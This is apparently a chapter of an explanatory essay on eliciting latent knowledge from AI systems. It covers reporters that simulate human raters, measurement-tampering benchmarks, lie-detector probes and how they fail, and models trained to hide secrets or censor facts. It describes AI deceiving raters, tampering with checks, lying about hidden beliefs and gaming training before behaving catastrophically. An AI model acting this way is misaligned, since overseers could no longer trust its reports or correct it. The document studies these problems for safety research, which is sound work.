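Developers could collect correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary rater. Suppose the person operating the vault secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the result truthfully. The operator exploits one of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

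Training might instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gives the same answers as the operator whenever the predictor understands the trick, so it fits the new labels as well as the direct translator does. It would still fail if a stronger AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The next idea is to have AI assistants teach the evaluators about transistors and anything else they don't understand. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and teach as well as possible. Even so, ordinary network training might discover useful facts with far less computation than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The evaluators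 would then always lack something the predictor had learned, and a reporter that simulated them would lack it too.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If answers can't separate the two reporters, differences in how they work might. Training could minimize

error on the answers + λ · penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since both reporters have the same error, training should favor the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues try several penalties and find a counterexample to each.

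A penalty on complexity may favor the direct translator when the predictor is small but the human simulator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. The dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of people stays the same size. As a made-up example, suppose the simulator always takes 100 pages to describe, and the dictionary takes 20 pages for a small predictor and 10 more each time the predictor doubles in size. After nine doublings, the dictionary takes 110 pages, and the penalty favors the simulator.

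A penalty on computation time might favor the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to derive a person's conclusion. In a large enough predictor, however, the lookup could take longer than simulating the person. This counterexample is weaker than the others because, if the training questions required very difficult reasoning from the evidence, the simulator would need more computation too, and the translator might still need less. Christiano and colleagues leave this open as a promising direction.

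Penalizing a reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it uses should favor the translator in some cases but not others. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief took the diamond, while the simulator also needs to know what the camera will show afterward, in case the thief's picture falls down and reveals the theft. But if the thief first makes the camera permanently show a diamond, and only later decides whether to steal the real one, what the owner will believe is settled before the truth is. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so then finishes sooner than the translator, so the penalty favors that reporter instead.

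People could check the reporter for inconsistency by comparing its answers in pairs of nearly identical cases, where the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. If it reports tampering only where it is visible, it may be simulating a person. A more elaborate simulator might keep its answers consistent by accounting for these comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could do so with little enough computation that training would favor it, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

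They also consider penalizing reporters that would work with many different predictors. This is meant to penalize simulators, which need only the predicted video and could get it from any predictor. But a simulator could evade the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they didn't match the one it was trained with.

### When the predictor has different concepts

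If the predictor records what is at every point in space, a translator can find the diamond by searching those points. A predictor that represents the world as atoms or quantum fields would need a longer search, but we can imagine how it would work. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor that uses messy regularities we have no words for. They call the task of matching its concepts to ours ontology identification.

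This problem defeats their most ambitious plan for improving evaluators, which would search for the change to people's beliefs that lets them predict the videos best. The best beliefs might not include the concepts of diamonds or thieves, so people who adopted them could predict every video and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room.

The Othello network posed a mild version of the translation problem, because linear probes read its board well only after researchers found the right labels for the discs. They could confirm the labels because they knew the true position in every game. If a network encodes a fact that no person knows, nobody can check a proposed translation that way.

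In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a method meeting the worst-case standard exists at all.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the story of the vault into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They generated short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" change a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three checks then measure the list's shine, hardness and printed description. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three checks still indicate a diamond, for example because the code left a hard rock in its place and rewrote the other two checks.

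The training data had 5,000 simple programs on which the checks were always right and 20,000 harder ones on which they could be wrong. Of the harder programs, 40% passed all the checks with the diamond present and 10% passed them with it missing. The diamond was therefore missing in one in five of the harder programs that passed, and nothing in the training data showed which ones.

Roger and colleagues first trained a network to predict the results of the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector of fakes. One of their methods uses programs on which the checks disagree. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, something odd has happened, and a probe can learn to recognize the network's activations in such cases. If a program passes all three checks but the activations look similar to those cases, the result is probably fake.

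Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The paper says in one passage that they did not come close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in another that they almost matched it. On stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect.

Another dataset resembles the coding assistant's situation. The network reads a program and its tests, and the detector has to judge whether the program is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. None of the methods beat the simplest baselines on this dataset. The networks were poor at predicting the test results. The probe for disagreement also relies on failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence behind, and this dataset had none.

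The vault results are evidence that a detector can learn to distinguish what is true from what only appears true without true labels for the hard cases. But Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering tricks themselves, and no AI had searched for tricks that would get past the detector. They also used the true answers to decide which methods to present in the main paper. Developers who couldn't check any hard cases couldn't use this approach to tell a good detector from a bad one.

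### Looking for truth inside language models

Other researchers looked in the activations of ordinary language models for signs of whether a statement is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some early results. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in a network's activations that tracked whether statements were true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that hidden activations could predict the truth of a statement even when the text was misleading.

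These results show that truth-related information is present, but a human simulator could produce the same pattern. Informed people believe the truth about facts such as the capital of France, so a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting either what is true or what informed people believe.

Lie detectors try to catch a model contradicting its own beliefs, which is closer to what ELK requires. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of control answers. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a mistake in how the released code set the probe's threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

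Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, then tested four detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie about trivia. All four worked better on more capable models. Next, the researchers trained 13 models to hide something without any instructions in the prompt. One believed its user was a woman and used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

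The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.50.

| What the detector uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

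The fourth detector was another AI that read the model's written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

They also point out that all such tests are circular. To score a detector, researchers must already know that the model believes the opposite of what it wrote, so they can test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose.

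### Getting models to reveal what they hide

Developers might not need to read a model's activations if they can get it to reveal what it knows in its answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret and deny having it. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller AI auditor then tried to guess it. When the model refused to reveal the secret, methods that only controlled the text around its answer let the auditor guess correctly more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but much less often for the word. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

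Readers could not have worked out the user's gender from the refusals, so the successful methods must have drawn on information stored in the model and not just a reader's likely opinion. However, the gender was a simple fact with an ordinary name, and the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for.

Hidden knowledge also occurs in models not built for experiments. Chinese developers train their models to censor some political topics. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked such models 90 questions about those topics and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Over ten attempts at each question, one Qwen model's answers contained 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, its answers contained 73%.

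The extra training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have already known the additional facts. It is less clear that the model became honest in general, because training on ordinary conversations also helped, perhaps by partly undoing the censorship. No method removed every falsehood.

Casademunt and colleagues asked censored models to assess their own answers in two ways. When they presented an answer as another model's, the censored models judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when they asked the models to confess to mistakes in their last answer, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

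However, many people know and have written about the facts in this experiment, so a model could supply them by simulating a well-informed person instead of a censor. The training may have changed which human the model simulates without producing anything like a direct translator.

Harris and colleagues similarly change the evaluator described to the model. They trained a small model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned an amount that varied from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training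 runs did not produce this improvement.

If the values of s were evenly spread, honesty earned more reward than agreement in half of the training cases, and the model could tell which half from the prompt. So the model could learn honesty directly from cases where the grader rewarded it. There may be no such cases for a repair that no rater can check. A description of a perfect evaluator could also lead a model to simulate an extremely careful person, who would still miss whatever no person can understand.

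None of these experiments distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator on questions that people can't check. The vault programs and the planted secrets come closest, because the right answer wasn't simply what an observer would conclude. But the researchers knew the answer in both cases because they had built the situation.

### Are human concepts easy to find?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many human concepts reflect real structure in the world, so any system that learns to predict the world well will arrive at similar ones. If this is right, as Wentworth expects, a capable network probably has a fairly simple representation of whether a repair works, and a direct translator may need only a short dictionary even when the predictor is very large.

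The Othello network fits this hypothesis, since it formed an internal representation of the board that nobody had described to it. A result from Casademunt and colleagues fits too. They trained probes using general instructions to be accurate or inaccurate, and the probes then detected falsehoods about censored topics. In an experiment cited by Harris and colleagues, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on flawed labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors, and they did better if they had first trained on related material without labels. This suggests that a model can recover the intended concept from imperfect labels when it already represents that concept well.

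Other evidence is less encouraging. The strong models still copied some of their teachers' errors, especially systematic ones. The network that predicted taxi routes had nonexistent streets in its map, and the one that predicted orbits hadn't formed a usable concept of force. These networks were small and learned from narrow data, so they may be weak evidence about a system that learns about the world from much broader data. The failure of lie detectors on trained models is also weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a concept could be present in a form that the detectors missed.

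The hypothesis is also more plausible for clear concepts, such as whether a program crashes on 29 February, than for less clear ones, such as happiness. Wentworth notes that people's reports of their happiness before, during and after an experience often disagree, and he isn't sure that "happiness" names a single thing. If it covers several unrelated things, a system can't find the right one just by looking for natural structure. Tyre guessed that these things overlap enough to form a loose group.

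Even when a concept is natural, training still has to make it the one that guides the system. Tyre found some hope in human evolution. People everywhere learn what counts as high status in their own culture, and they pursue it through careers that didn't exist when our brains evolved. Natural selection therefore attached motivation to a fairly abstract concept. But Tyre admitted that he might be "drawing the target around where the arrow landed", since evolution did much worse at making people care about reproductive success.

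Even if the hypothesis holds, it may not settle the choice between the two reporters. "What this person believes" is also a natural concept, and a language model needs it to follow any story in which somebody is mistaken. So if natural concepts make the direct translator simple, they could make the human simulator simple too.

### Would a complete solution make ratings safe?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre asked what would happen if someone solved ELK completely, so that raters could know and understand everything the AI knew. The raters still wouldn't know everything, but the AI could no longer exploit facts hidden from them. Tyre thought that might be enough to make ratings safe.

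Wentworth answered "maybe". He thought training on ratings would be a rather silly choice by then, because developers with such complete access to the system could find the concept they wanted inside it and aim its planning directly at that concept. If they used ratings anyway, he expected them to get past the problems he and Tyre had discussed but run into others.

Raters can't learn about consequences the AI never considers. An assistant that hasn't thought about how its repair affects refunds can't report that effect. Training could make this worse. If reports of harmful side effects lower the ratings, an assistant that doesn't work out the side effects will score better than one that does and honestly reports them.

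Training could also produce a habit that fools raters without the system representing the deception. The system controlling the simulated robot hand that hovered in front of the camera had no concept of a rater, so it had no knowledge of the trick for even a perfect direct translator to report.

Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about using a solution to ELK to build a reward that would be safe to maximize, and they think much of the difficulty of building one lies in ELK. But they agree that a good reward wouldn't be enough. A system could earn the reward throughout training while pursuing some other goal, then behave catastrophically once people relied on the system.
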